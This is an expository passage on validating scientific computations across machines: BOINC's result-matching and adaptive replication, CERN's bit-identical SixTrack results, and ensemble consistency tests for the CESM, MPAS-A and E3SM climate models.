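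Rounding can change the order of weak candidates near the end of the list, so two honest hosts may list different signals in hundredth place. The server therefore accepts an unmatched candidate if it might have narrowly missed the other host's list. Any program that ranks results or applies a cutoff can turn a tiny difference into a visible one.

Allen and colleagues also reduced the differences so that a narrow tolerance would be enough. They used the same compiler for Windows, Mac and Linux, gave CPUs and GPUs the same precomputed table of sines and cosines, and avoided FMA instructions on NVIDIA GPUs. The remaining differences were hard to predict. They wrote one version of the program for NVIDIA GPUs and another that ran on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. To their surprise, results from AMD and NVIDIA GPUs agreed better when the two ran different versions than when they ran the same one.

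In 2010 the project found its first new pulsar, a rotating neutron star that sends out regular radio pulses. The two matching results came from a couple's home computer in Iowa and a mail server at a German university.

A tolerance has weaknesses even for well-behaved programs. A cheater who can estimate the answer to within 1% doesn't need to calculate it. Two results can also match a third without matching each other. With a tolerance of 0.1 Hz, 5.00 Hz and 5.16 Hz both match 5.08 Hz, but they differ from each other by 0.16 Hz. The results the server accepts can then depend on which ones arrive first.

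A tolerance is useless for chaotic programs. Two sequences generated by the one-line equation from the first section soon look unrelated even if they start almost alike, although both stay between 0 and 1. A tolerance wide enough to accept both would accept nearly any number in that range, including one a cheater made up. Long-run averages would still agree, but the server usually has only two results for each job, too few for a statistical test.

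### Comparing only similar machines

BOINC handles chaotic programs with homogeneous redundancy. The server sorts hosts into classes whose members should produce identical results. After it sends a job to one host, it sends further copies only to hosts in the same class, and it can then require the outputs to match byte for byte. BOINC offers a coarse classification by operating system and processor maker, and a finer one that also considers the processor model. A related option requires all copies of a job to use the same version of the program, because CPU and GPU versions may give results that are valid but not comparable.

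If the classes are too broad, honest hosts still return different results. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found differences between 32-bit and 64-bit Intel processors, which the coarse classification can put in the same class. With classes that are too narrow, a job may wait a long time for a suitable second host. In a 2004 forum thread, *@Markku*, volunteers recalled a project where nearly all the work had become tied to Linux machines, leaving everyone else's computers idle. One volunteer blamed a bug in one version of Linux.

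Homogeneous redundancy can also hide errors. If a bug produces the same wrong answer on every machine in a class, the copies match and the server accepts them. In *Windows vs Mac Validation*, an Einstein@Home volunteer reported a result that did not match one from a Mac. The server had sent the third copy to another Mac, and the volunteer wondered which result the server would have accepted if that copy had gone to a Windows machine. Comparing Macs only with Macs would have prevented this mismatch, but it would also have hidden the disagreement between the two systems.

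One volunteer in the 2004 thread asked whether CERN's LHC@home would rather find and eliminate the source of the differences. The CERN team did this for its main program.

### Removing the differences: SixTrack

SixTrack simulates protons circulating in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's ring-shaped accelerator. Physicists use it to find out how far from the ideal path a proton can start without eventually being lost. Simulating one turn around the ring takes about 10,000 steps, each with at least ten floating-point operations. The motion can be chaotic, and some studies follow each proton for a million turns, which takes at least 10^11 operations per proton.

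In *Investigation of Numerical Precision Issues of Long Term Single Particle Tracking*, McIntosh, De Maria and Giovannozzi compared pairs of protons that started almost together. The details of how long the two protons in a pair survived were unrelated, but the overall map of stable and unstable starting points hardly changed. Statistical consistency would therefore be enough for the physics. But to check a single job from a stranger's computer, the physicists need identical bits, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from chaos or a fault.

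The work began on office computers at CERN, before the public took part. In 2006, McIntosh, Schmidt and de Dinechin reported in *Massive Tracking on Heterogeneous Platforms* that the first 1,500 jobs gave stability limits that were, on average, within 3 parts in 1,000 of those from CERN's Linux machines, but the results were not identical bit for bit. The team traced the differences to the conversion of decimal input to binary, where Windows 2000 and Windows XP sometimes disagreed by one unit in the last digit. According to McIntosh's slides for the paper, this affected 1,115 of 60 million numbers, spread over 505 of 600 input files. These differences disappeared after the team bought a newer compiler from the company whose compiler it already used on Linux.

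They then simulated the collider's two beams acting on each other, and a few jobs per thousand gave different results on 32-bit and 64-bit processors. They compared the binary numbers from two runs to find the first turn on which they differed, then traced the difference to the step, the line of code and finally the operation, an exponential function. The logarithm had the same problem, because both functions relied on built-in processor instructions that gave slightly different results on different chips.

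Such differences are rare, which makes them hard to find by testing. In one test, the team calculated the exponential of a million numbers on three types of processor. Each pair of processors disagreed on two to seven of the results, always by one unit in the last digit. But a beam simulation calls the function so often, and chaos magnifies any difference so quickly, that even a few disagreements per million spoiled the comparison. The team considered limiting each study to one type of processor.

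Instead they replaced the functions with crlibm, a library from the École normale supérieure in Lyon that returns correctly rounded results. Writing such a library is difficult because the exact value may lie almost halfway between two neighboring floating-point numbers. For example, if a program rounds to three digits and has only narrowed a value to between 2.3449 and 2.3451, the result could be 2.34 or 2.35. The program has to calculate more digits until only one result is possible.

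Correct rounding takes little extra time on average because hard cases are rare. On a Pentium 4, crlibm's exponential took 18% longer than the standard one on average, but its slowest call took more than seven times as long as the standard function's slowest. According to McIntosh's slides, SixTrack as a whole ran at most 10% slower. Because a correctly rounded result is unique, CERN could later switch to another correctly rounded library and still get bit-identical results.

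The complete method was to call crlibm for all such functions, use one company's compiler on both systems, turn off the extra-precise format that some processors use internally, avoid instructions found only on newer chips, and build the libraries into the program so that it did not depend on the host's own. In the tests that followed, the only differences came from a few failing computers. After more than a million jobs, McIntosh and colleagues were confident, but could not prove, that any remaining difference came from faulty or overclocked hardware.

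LHC@home, which ran on up to 60,000 volunteers' machines, could then compare results from any two PCs bit for bit. It ran each job at least three times and accepted a result when two runs gave identical output. It rejected less than 3% of results, a rate similar to that of other projects.

CERN has to maintain this property as the program changes. In *SixTrack V and runtime environment*, De Maria, Andersson and colleagues (2020) describe nightly tests that check whether versions for different platforms still agree. They were also revising the code that simulates collimators, the blocks that catch stray protons, because it did not yet give the same results on every platform. For a new library that runs on GPUs, they accepted small differences from SixTrack over 100 turns.

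### Two validated results that differed

In March 2013 McIntosh reported a problem he had first found about four months earlier. One job had two validated results that did not match, although two hosts had agreed on each. McIntosh (2013) explains in *Results discrepancies* that the server compared about 50 numbers for each pair of simulated protons, usually for 30 pairs, and required every bit to match. In this job 20 of the numbers for each pair differed, but only after about the first seven digits, so the physics was hardly affected.

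McIntosh reran the job at CERN with several compilers, then with a newer version of SixTrack, and again on volunteers' machines. Every run gave the same answer, and the two hosts that had produced the odd result appeared to be working properly. A larger check, probably of tens of thousands of jobs, found five more discrepancies. In one, two characters in the file had changed, probably after validation. The other four were unexplained.

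Some volunteers suggested requiring three matching results. McIntosh tried this on 30,000 jobs in April and still found five discrepancies. Independent hardware faults are unlikely to explain them. If 3% of results were wrong, as in 2006, all three copies of a job would be wrong about once in 37,000 jobs. Even then, the server would accept the result only if all three hosts had made exactly the same mistake. A common cause was more likely, and a third copy offers little protection against errors of that kind.

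McIntosh suspected the compiler or the way the program arranged data in memory, and wondered whether bit-identical results were impossible. On May 31 he reported a bug in SixTrack: one routine called another with two arguments instead of three. In such cases the second routine typically uses a leftover value for the missing argument, as in the bug suspected in EC-Earth 3.1. That value could be the same on several machines and different on others, which would fit the pattern. But McIntosh wrote only that the bug "could explain everything or nothing", and the thread ends without a test showing whether fixing it stopped the discrepancies.

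The question was still partly open four years later, when a volunteer, Weber (2017), asked in *SixTrack* whether the server should compare Windows results with Linux ones. McIntosh replied that SixTrack gave identical bits across operating systems and compilers, but that he was still studying a very small percentage of numerical errors, which he now suspected came from computers with very large, fast memories. By 2020 LHC@home was running every SixTrack job twice, so it had not made a third copy a permanent safeguard.

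In June 2017 a simpler fault did more damage. The server treated empty result files as valid, and for unknown reasons hosts had begun to return many more of them. The server could therefore accept two matching empty files and reject a correct result from another host. McIntosh considered sending out five copies of each job but called this a waste of volunteers' resources. The better solution was to reject empty files. Einstein@Home checks each result by itself before comparing it with others, which guards against this kind of error.

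### Checking reliable hosts less often

Running every job twice wastes half of the computing power that volunteers donate. BOINC can reduce this waste with adaptive replication, which checks hosts with good records less often. For each host and program version, the server counts the consecutive jobs, N, whose results matched another host's. The counts are separate because a computer may be reliable when it uses its CPU but not its GPU. Until N passes a threshold, the server also sends every job to a second host. After that, it does so with a probability that falls toward zero as N grows. A failed check resets N to zero, and the server goes back to sending all of that host's jobs to a second host until N passes the threshold again.

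Anderson gives no formula, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the threshold is 10, and after that the server checks a job with probability 10/N. Since N rises only when a job passes a check, it takes N/10 jobs on average to get from N to N + 1. The number of jobs n that a faultless host completes before it reaches N is therefore about

$$n \approx 10 + \sum_{k=10}^{N-1}\frac{k}{10} \approx \frac{N^2}{20}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \sqrt{20n}.$$

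Each check costs one extra run, so the average number of runs per job is 1 + N/n:

| Jobs completed | Checks passed | Chance that the next job is checked | Runs per job so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 44 | 23% | 1.44 |
| 500 | 100 | 10% | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 447 | 2% | 1.04 |

Korpela and colleagues report a similar experience at SETI@home, where replication at first used half of the project's computing power. After the project began to gradually exempt hosts that had proven reliable, that share fell to a few percent. The server still checked these hosts at random, and a host that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results.

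Checking fewer jobs lets more errors through. Under the example rule, a volunteer who passes 100 checks and then starts faking results has a one-in-ten chance of being checked on each job, so on average nine fakes get through before the server catches one. The volunteer has done about 500 honest jobs by the time the faking starts, so the fakes make up less than 2% of their results. Anderson concludes that adaptive replication can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious.

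That holds for the average over many jobs. A volunteer who had passed 100 checks and wanted to falsify one particular job would succeed nine times out of ten. This hardly matters in a search through billions of radio signals, but it would matter a great deal if something important depended on a single result.

Slightly faulty machines are also hard to catch. McIntosh posted LHC@home's records from March 2015 for hosts that had returned at least one invalid result. One host had 48 valid results and 210 invalid ones, and would almost never pass ten checks in a row. Another had 44,185 valid results and 870 invalid ones, or about 51 valid results for each invalid one. If its errors were random, it would often reach N = 50, where the server would check only one job in five and miss most of its errors.

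### Untrusted hosts and a trusted server

When a laboratory moves a climate model to a new computer, it usually controls both machines and nobody gains by faking the output, so climate modelers design their tests to find mistakes. Volunteer projects, including climate projects such as Climateprediction.net, have to deal with people who may lie. Allen and colleagues say BOINC's basic assumption is that everything except the project's own servers is unreliable, perhaps maliciously so.

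The server therefore has a great deal of control. It supplies the program and input, assigns jobs to hosts, compares the results and keeps the records. Volunteers must trust it too, since they run its software on their own computers. To protect them, BOINC requires projects to sign their programs digitally and recommends keeping the signing key on a computer that never connects to a network.

BOINC's checks also depend on hosts not colluding. If a group controlled 1% of all hosts and agreed on the same fake answers, both copies of a job would go to its members about once in 10,000 jobs. Homogeneous redundancy makes collusion easier because the server chooses from fewer hosts. If the group owned 10% of the machines in a rare class, it would receive both copies of one in a hundred of the jobs sent to that class. With adaptive replication, a single trusted member could often get a fake answer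 accepted. Requiring the two hosts to have different owners offers limited protection when accounts are anonymous, since one person may be able to open several.

So far these projects have had little reason to fear an organized attack, because a successful cheater gains only credit. They also have many hosts, so they can easily find an unrelated machine when two results disagree. Where there are only two parties, such as rival states, they may have no third machine that both accept as neutral and no server that both trust to assign the work.

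## A statistical test for climate models: the ensemble consistency test

Because climate models are chaotic, a laboratory that moves one to a new computer can't simply check that the results match the old ones within a set tolerance. Removing every source of rounding differences, as CERN tried to do for SixTrack, would be a huge task for a model with more than a million lines of code that scientists keep changing. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which leads the development of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), therefore tests for statistical consistency, checking whether a new version's results fall within the range that the old version produces when its starting conditions change very slightly.

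### Error growth and expert judgment

An earlier NCAR test, published by Rosinski and Williamson in 1997, used only the first two days of a simulation. A modeler ran the old version of the model twice on a trusted machine, changing the starting temperatures by about 10^-14 degrees for the second run, and ran the new version once. *A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes two conditions the new version had to meet. During the first few time steps, its difference from the old version had to stay within 10 to 100 times the rounding error. During the first few days, that difference could not grow faster than the difference between the two trusted runs.

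The test could catch serious mistakes. NCAR's testing guide shows it rejecting a port in which someone had accidentally changed the greenhouse gas concentrations, and another in which a diffusion coefficient was 15% too high. But it missed a deliberate change to mixing in the ocean, because the ocean and atmosphere models exchanged data only once per simulated day. By the time the change reached the atmosphere, errors in the ocean had already grown as large as rounding alone would have made them.

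The method also assumes that, even in the trusted version, a rounding-sized change stays small for the first few time steps. NCAR had to edit its code to keep this true. *How do I verify that my port of the CCM to machine X is correct?* describes how NCAR added a margin of 0.0001 to a line in the lake code that compared two neighboring layers, so that a rounding error could no longer change the result of the comparison.

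CAM5, a version of CESM's atmosphere model with much more detailed physics, could not meet the requirement. Wan and colleagues give three reasons. Its half-hour time step is long for many of the processes it simulates, so each step changes the atmosphere a lot and can make a tiny initial difference noticeable. Its radiation code seeded a random number generator with the last digits of the air pressure, so any rounding difference changed the random numbers. The larger program also had more thresholds and more divisions by small numbers. Modelers had kept the test usable for the previous version by simulating a planet covered in water and switching off the most sensitive code. That no longer worked with CAM5, and NCAR's instructions said that only a full climate simulation could validate a port.

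Modelers ran a full simulation, typically of 400 years, compared it with one from a trusted machine, and gave the results to a senior climate scientist for approval. Wan and colleagues call this method SIEVE, for "Subjective Independent Examination and Verification by Experts", and suspected in 2017 that it was still the most common.

### One hundred and fifty-one versions of the same year

Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, proposed a method that needs less computing and does not depend on one person's judgment. The CESM Ensemble Consistency Test (CESM-ECT) starts with a reference ensemble of 151 one-year runs on a trusted machine. These runs differ only in random changes of order 10^-14 to the starting temperatures. Within hours, the differences grow to the size of the errors in a weather forecast's starting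 data. One year is too short to define a climate but long enough to show how much annual averages vary by chance.

The test then reduces each run to 120 numbers. The atmosphere model produced 134 variables, such as cloud cover and dust. Baker and colleagues dropped 14 that were redundant or never varied, and averaged each of the remaining 120 over the year and the globe.

Checking these 120 averages one at a time would not work well. Fifty-two of them were highly correlated with others, so a single unusual feature could make many variables look wrong at once. Separate checks would also miss values that are normal individually but make no sense together. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulation with heavy rain and no clouds.

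Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with both problems. It replaces the variables with the same number of new quantities, called principal components, which are uncorrelated across the ensemble. Each component is a weighted sum of all the variables, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component is the sum that varies most from run to run, and each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

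For example, suppose a model has only two variables, cloud cover c and rainfall q, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The components are (c + q)/√2, with a variance of 1.9, and (c − q)/√2, with a variance of 0.1. If a new run has c = −1.5 and q = 1.5, neither value is unusual by itself. But the second component is −2.1, which is 6.7 standard deviations from its mean, because the run has far too much rain for its cloud cover.

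For a new run with global averages x_i, the test calculates a score for each component k:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\sum_{i=1}^{120} P_{ik}\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{s_i}.$$

Here μ_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of variable i in the reference ensemble, P_ik is the weight of variable i in component k, and σ_k is the standard deviation of component k across the ensemble. Component k fails in that run if z_k is above 2 or below −2.

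To check a new version, the user makes three one-year runs, again with slightly different starting temperatures. The test rejects the version if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

Most users of PCA keep only the few components that vary most. Baker and colleagues kept 50 because a bug may show up in a combination of variables that hardly varies in correct runs, such as the difference between rain and clouds in the example. The method also needs more reference runs than variables, so they used 151 runs for 120 variables.

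The reference ensemble covers fewer simulated years than the old 400-year run, and all its members can run at the same time, each taking a couple of hours on fewer than a thousand processor cores. CESM's engineers make a new ensemble when they deliberately change the model's climate, usually several times a year, and publish a small summary file with each version. Someone who installs CESM on a new machine therefore only has to do the three new runs. NCAR set up a website where users could upload their runs for comparison.

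### Nine time steps

Wan and colleagues still thought the test took a lot of computing time, since a follow-up study had proposed enlarging the reference ensemble to 453 runs. In *Nine time steps*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) reduced that time by stopping each run after nine steps, about four and a half simulated hours. Many modelers had believed CAM5 varied too much in its first steps for such a comparison, and Milroy and colleagues write that they tried it largely out of curiosity.

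In a first comparison between one run and a slightly perturbed copy, the global averages of most variables differed from the start, and by the tenth step nearly all of them agreed to only a few digits. A rule based on the size of a rounding error would therefore fail. But in 30 perturbed runs, most variables still had a measurable and limited spread at step nine, which is all that an ensemble test needs. The short version, the ultra-fast test (UF-ECT), uses the values at step nine instead of yearly averages and otherwise works like the original.

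A nine-step run took about a seventieth of the processor time of a one-year run, and most of that time went to starting up and writing output. The team chose 350 reference runs, which together took about as much processor time as five one-year runs.

They chose this number by testing the model against itself. They repeatedly drew ensembles of various sizes from a pool of 801 runs, picked 30 of the remaining runs, and applied the test to all 4,060 possible sets of three runs from those 30. The failure rate is the share of these sets that the test rejects. With 350 reference runs, the median failure rate was below 0.5% and varied little from draw to draw.

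For years almost nobody outside the CESM community used the method, partly because its settings had grown up around one model. Price-Broncucia and colleagues therefore wrote a recipe for other models and tried it on MPAS-A, a global atmosphere model whose name stands for Model for Prediction Across Scales. It has five steps:

1. Make an exploratory ensemble with ten times as many runs as output variables. MPAS-A had 43 usable variables, so the team made 430 runs.
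2. Choose the length of the runs. At first the temperature changes have barely reached the other variables, whose global averages are spread in odd ways across the ensemble. Later most of the distributions become bell-shaped. The right length is the point at which the number of variables that fail a standard test for this shape levels off, which took 12 steps, or 2.4 simulated hours.
3. Remove variables that are constant, take only whole-number values, or are exact combinations of others.
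4. Count how many components account for 95% of the variance, using larger and larger ensembles until the count stops rising. It settled at 26.
5. Set the limit for each score and the size of the final reference ensemble so that the false alarm rate is at most 0.5%. For MPAS-A, a limit of two standard deviations and 200 runs were enough.

### The false alarm rate

If the scores of sound runs follow a bell curve and the test knows their standard deviations exactly, anyone can calculate the false alarm rate. The chance that a given component fails in a given run is

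$$r = 2\,\Phi(-2) = 0.0455,$$

where Φ(−2) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. The factor of 2 adds the upper tail. The component counts against the new version if it fails in exactly two of the three runs, which can happen in three ways, or in all three:

$$p = 3r^2(1-r) + r^3 \approx 0.006.$$

The test rejects a sound version when at least three of its N components do this. If the components are independent, the probability is

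$$F(N) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

| Components | Limit, in standard deviations | Calculated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (MPAS-A) | 2.00 | 0.05% |
| 50 (CESM in 2015) | 2.00 | 0.35% |
| 130 (CESM 2.3) | 2.00 | 4.5% |
| 130 (CESM 2.3) | 2.24 | 0.2% |

The two-out-of-three rule is the main reason the false alarm rate is low. With a single new run and 50 components, the same formula with r in place of p gives a rate of about 40%.

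The table also shows why the test's settings have to change as the model grows. The number of usable output variables rose from 108 in CESM 1.3 to 275 in CESM 2.3, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues needed 130 components to account for 95% of the variance. With the old limit, the test would have rejected about 1 in 22 sound versions. Raising the limit to 2.24 lowers r to 0.025 and p to 0.0019.

Measured rates are higher than calculated ones, partly because real distributions are not perfect bell curves. A bigger problem is that the test has to estimate each component's standard deviation from a limited number of runs, and the errors lean in a particular direction. If λ_i is the true variance of component i and l_i is the estimate from n runs, then on average

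$$E(l_i) \approx \lambda_i\left[1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\right].$$

Every component with a larger variance than component i adds a negative term to the sum, so the test tends to underestimate the smallest variances. It then sets the limits for those components too tight and rejects valid runs. It also overestimates the largest variances, which makes it miss real changes, so the two errors do not cancel.

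Each component with a much larger variance contributes about −1/n to the relative bias in a component's estimated variance, where n is the number of reference runs. Suppose 129 components have much larger variances than a given component, and the rest have much smaller ones. With 350 reference runs, the given component's estimated variance would be about 37% too low. The limit of 2.24 estimated standard deviations would then equal only 1.78 true standard deviations, and a sound run would exceed it 7.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. With 1,800 runs, the estimated variance would be about 7% too low.

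This is why CESM 2.3 needs such a large reference ensemble. The number of components needed settled at 130 only beyond about 1,450 runs, and the measured false alarm rate fell to about 0.5% at 1,800. Price-Broncucia and colleagues had aimed for a calculated rate of 0.2% to allow for the measured rate being higher. On a finer grid the measured rate was 0.6%, which they considered close enough to keep the same settings. If a short run still takes a seventieth of the computation of a one-year run, 1,800 short runs take about as much as 26 one-year runs. A user still has to make only three short runs.

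Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% adds up when people run a test often. NCAR applies the test to new test releases of CESM on every machine and compiler it supports. With ten such combinations, about one sound release in twenty would set off at least one false alarm. A false alarm wastes some work among colleagues, but it could do far more harm between rivals.

### What the test catches

In 2015 climate scientists gave Baker and colleagues eleven parameter changes that they expected to alter the climate. The test detected ten. Lowering a dust emission factor from 0.55 to 0.45 made nine components fail, and each of the other nine detected changes made at least 24 fail. Five harmless changes, such as using another compiler or turning off optimization, each made at most two components fail, below the threshold of three. Ports to other supercomputers gave less clear-cut results.

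The eleventh change weakened horizontal diffusion, which smooths out small features in the simulated atmosphere, by 10%. It passed with only one failing component. Diffusion affects extremes such as heavy rain, but it moves heat and moisture around without changing their total much, so a yearly global average hardly registers it. The short test does better here because it looks at a single moment, before a year of averaging blurs the difference. Milroy and colleagues found several changes on which the two versions of the test disagree, and measured their failure rates with 30 runs each:

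| Change | One-year test | Nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker horizontal diffusion | 33.0% | 100% |
| Glacier ice that reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Different random number generator | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method | 2.5% | 100% |
| No reflected sunlight north of 57° N | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Faster drainage of water from soil | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The glacier result surprised the team because the change affected only 0.36% of grid cells. A new random number generator also fails the short test, though nobody expects it to alter the climate. Milroy and colleagues designed the last two changes artificially to go undetected by the short test, after none of the changes that scientists and engineers suggested had done so. The short runs begin on January 1, when the far north is almost dark, so its reflectivity makes no difference.

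Milroy and colleagues recommend running the short test first, accepting a pass, and running the one-year test only after a failure. If the one-year test then passes, either the change doesn't matter or its effect takes more than a year to appear. Someone who understands the change has to decide which, so in these cases the method still relies on the expert judgment it was meant to replace.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues checked their settings for MPAS-A in the same way. Changing the compiler, the optimization level, the number of cores or the order of some operations gave failure rates between 0.17% and 0.44%, all below the target of 0.5%. They then varied four physical parameters by amounts from 0.1% to 100%. The test always caught a change of 10% in either direction. For three of the parameters, it began to miss changes at some point between 10% and 1%. The fourth was the height at which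 the model starts to damp vertical motion, normally 22,000 meters, and the test detected even a shift of 0.1%, or 22 meters.

The most realistic trial involved a common programming mistake. Code in MPAS-A sets a minimum viscosity in the top three layers of the atmosphere, equal to 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3 of a constant. The team rewrote it as a loop that handles any number of layers, once correctly and once with an off-by-one error that changed the fractions to 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Even the correct loop changed the output bits, so a bitwise comparison would have rejected both versions. After six simulated hours, the root mean square differences from the original horizontal winds were too similar to tell the loops apart, at 0.12430 meters per second for the correct one and 0.12436 for the faulty one. The consistency test rejected the correct loop 0.22% of the time and the faulty one 100% of the time.

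The test has also exposed unintentional errors. When CESM's developers replaced their sea-ice code with a newer version, CICE5, they expected the climate to stay the same, and tests of the sea-ice code alone had not revealed a problem. But Baker and colleagues found that 19 or 20 components failed with each of three compilers, compared with at most one for the old code. The developers then found several errors in the mode CESM uses when ice cover is fixed in advance, along with parameters that needed adjusting.

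However, a failure does not show where the fault lies. One version of Intel's compiler, at a high optimization setting, made 38 components fail. Finding the cause in such a large program would have taken so long that the team preferred to avoid that compiler version.

### Oceans, lower precision and the choice of reference

A global average hides any change that warms one region and cools another by the same amount. This rarely matters in atmosphere models, because almost every real change also shifts the average of some variable. Ocean models have far fewer variables and change more slowly, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues note that averaging erased the effects of some changes to one ocean model. NCAR's ocean test, POP-ECT, therefore compares values at each grid point instead of using global averages or PCA. ESMCI's *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)*, the documentation for these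 tools, recommends comparing a single new ocean run with 40 one-year reference runs.

Using the test to check lower-precision models is still an unsolved problem. Many programs run faster in single precision, and modelers would like to know when it is safe to use. Milroy and colleagues switched one routine to single precision and the model passed the test, but the rest of the model still used double precision. When the whole model uses single precision, the test's three new runs are identical. Single-precision numbers near 300, a typical temperature in kelvins, are about 0.00003 apart, so the change of 10^-14 that should make the runs differ is lost to rounding.

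The two-out-of-three rule then does not protect against false alarms. Even if single precision did no harm, the formula above gives a false alarm rate of about 11% for MPAS-A instead of 0.05%. In March 2024, Baker's slides *Ensemble Consistency Tests for ESM Development* listed a single-precision run of MPAS-A with a failure rate of 100%. The 2025 paper omits this result and calls the comparison of different precisions an open question. The model's developers expected such a run to fail, so the result may well have been right, but the test could not establish that.

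Like any comparison with a trusted machine, the test can't show which of two versions is right. Price-Broncucia and colleagues stress that the failing version may follow the laws of physics more closely, and even turning on FMA can cause a failure. If the reference ensemble contains a bug, the test will fail a version that fixes it and pass one that preserves it. Baker and colleagues concede that they can never be certain their reference ensemble captures every acceptable result. Their confidence in it rests partly on the experience of CESM's scientists, so the choice of reference is still partly subjective.

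### Equal ensembles and time-step errors

The Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM), which the US Department of Energy supports, uses other statistical tests. In *Towards Ensuring Statistical Climate Reproducibility of Earth System Models*, Mahajan, Kelleher and colleagues distinguish changes that should not affect the climate's statistics, such as ports and code rewrites, from those that should, such as new physics. One of E3SM's tests compares two ensembles, each with 30 low-resolution runs of 14 months (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2023, *Improvements in Reproducibility Testing Through False Discovery Rate Correction*). The test is a form of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples.

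Each new version therefore needs 35 simulated years, while NCAR's test needs three, or about 13.5 simulated hours in its nine-step form. But the equal ensembles show how much the new version varies, and three runs reveal little about that. If a bug made the model less variable without shifting its averages, its scores would stay close to zero and it would pass NCAR's test.

Comparing many variables separately brings back the problem of false alarms. With 100 variables and a 5% threshold for each, about five will differ by chance. In *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction*, Kelleher and Mahajan (2026) address this with a standard correction. For each of m variables, the program calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. It sorts these from smallest to largest, finds the last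 one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and counts only the variables up to that point as different. This limits the expected share of false positives among them to α. A referee of the draft, *Enhanced Climate Reproducibility Testing with False Discovery Rate Correction* (2025), tended to agree that the correction maintains or improves the test's ability to detect real changes. But the referee noted that the evidence covered only one type of test, one ensemble size and annual global averages.

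Wan and colleagues avoid long runs altogether. Any model that advances in steps makes an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter. They measure this error for the trusted version by comparing it with a reference solution, and require the new version to have the same error. In E3SM's implementation, the quantity of interest is the difference between the two errors,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{RMSD}(\text{new},\,\text{reference}) - \mathrm{RMSD}(\text{trusted},\,\text{reference}),$$

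where RMSD is the root mean square difference. The new version fails if the average of Δ over the ensemble is significantly above zero, at the 99.5% confidence level, for any variable at any time step. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where most of the team worked, reported that all the runs could finish within a few minutes on a large supercomputer (PNNL, 2017).

The method is faster but less thorough. It tracks about ten variables and can detect only bugs that affect them. Code that only calculates output, such as the highest temperature of each day, doesn't affect the rest of the simulation, so the method would miss an error there. NCAR's test can catch such an error if the output is among its variables.

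E3SM's developers have also gone back to the idea behind the 1997 test. *A First look at a new method to detect problems in ACME atmosphere code* describes how they follow small perturbations through the calculations within a single time step, instead of letting them build up over many steps. An unexpected jump in the perturbations may indicate a problem in the code.

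## Disputed moves to new supercomputers

When Baker and colleagues published NCAR's consistency test in 2015, they also used it to check moves to other machines. Their reference runs came from Yellowstone, a supercomputer at NCAR. They ran the same version of CESM on nine other combinations of machine and compiler that its developers support, and expected all nine to pass. Six did. The test rejects a setup if at least three of its 50 components fail:

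| Machine | Hardware | Compiler | Failing components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | AMD processors | PGI | 0 | Pass |
| Goldbach | Intel cluster | Intel | 0 | Pass |
| Goldbach | Intel cluster | PGI | 0 | Pass |
| Hopper | Cray XE6 | PGI | 1 | Pass |
| Edison | Cray XC30 | Intel | 1 | Pass |
| Janus | Intel processors | Intel | 1 | Pass |
| Eos | Cray XC30 | Intel | 4 | Fail |
| Blue Waters | Cray XE6 | PGI | 5 | Fail |
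| Mira | IBM Blue Gene/Q | IBM | 5 | Fail |

Eos at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Blue Waters at the University of Illinois, and Mira at Argonne National Laboratory all failed narrowly. By contrast, most of the deliberate changes to the model's physics had made at least 24 components fail.

The type of hardware did not determine which machines failed. Eos and Edison were the same Cray model and both used Intel's compiler, but only Eos failed. Blue Waters and Hopper also shared a Cray model and a compiler brand, but only Blue Waters failed. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If a sound setup fails 0.5% of the time, as the team intended, the probability that at least three of nine sound setups fail is about 1 in 100,000. If sound setups fail 5% of the time, the probability is still below 1%.

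The team then made seven more sets of three runs on each of Mira and Blue Waters. It also made three more reference ensembles of 151 runs each on Yellowstone: one with the PGI compiler, one with the GNU compiler, and one with Intel's compiler and no optimization. It compared all eight sets from each machine with all four ensembles. The number of failing components varied with the ensemble, but with every ensemble some sets passed and others failed.

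So the choice of compiler for the reference runs was not the main cause. A sound version should fail about once in 200 tries, so a machine that fails repeatedly probably differs from Yellowstone, though not by much. Baker and colleagues wrote that these borderline cases show how hard it is to tell a bug from natural variability. They added that such a difference may not matter for the climate, which depends on more than one year and on regional patterns as well as global averages.

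The failure with 38 components was clear, and it came from version 15 of Intel's compiler at a high optimization setting. On the same machine, only one component failed with version 15 at the default setting, and only one failed with each of two older versions at the high setting. Only the combination of version 15 and high optimization made many components fail, so the team suspected the compiler rather than the climate model.

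### A bug that showed up only on Mira

Mira had failed the test once before, while the team was still developing it. A trial release of CESM failed decisively on Mira but passed on every other machine. The team studied Mira's output at length and found that the simulated atmosphere's energy balance was wrong. It traced the fault to the cloud generator, a part of the program that uses random numbers to represent clouds. The bug affected only "big-endian" machines, and Mira was the only such machine in the group.

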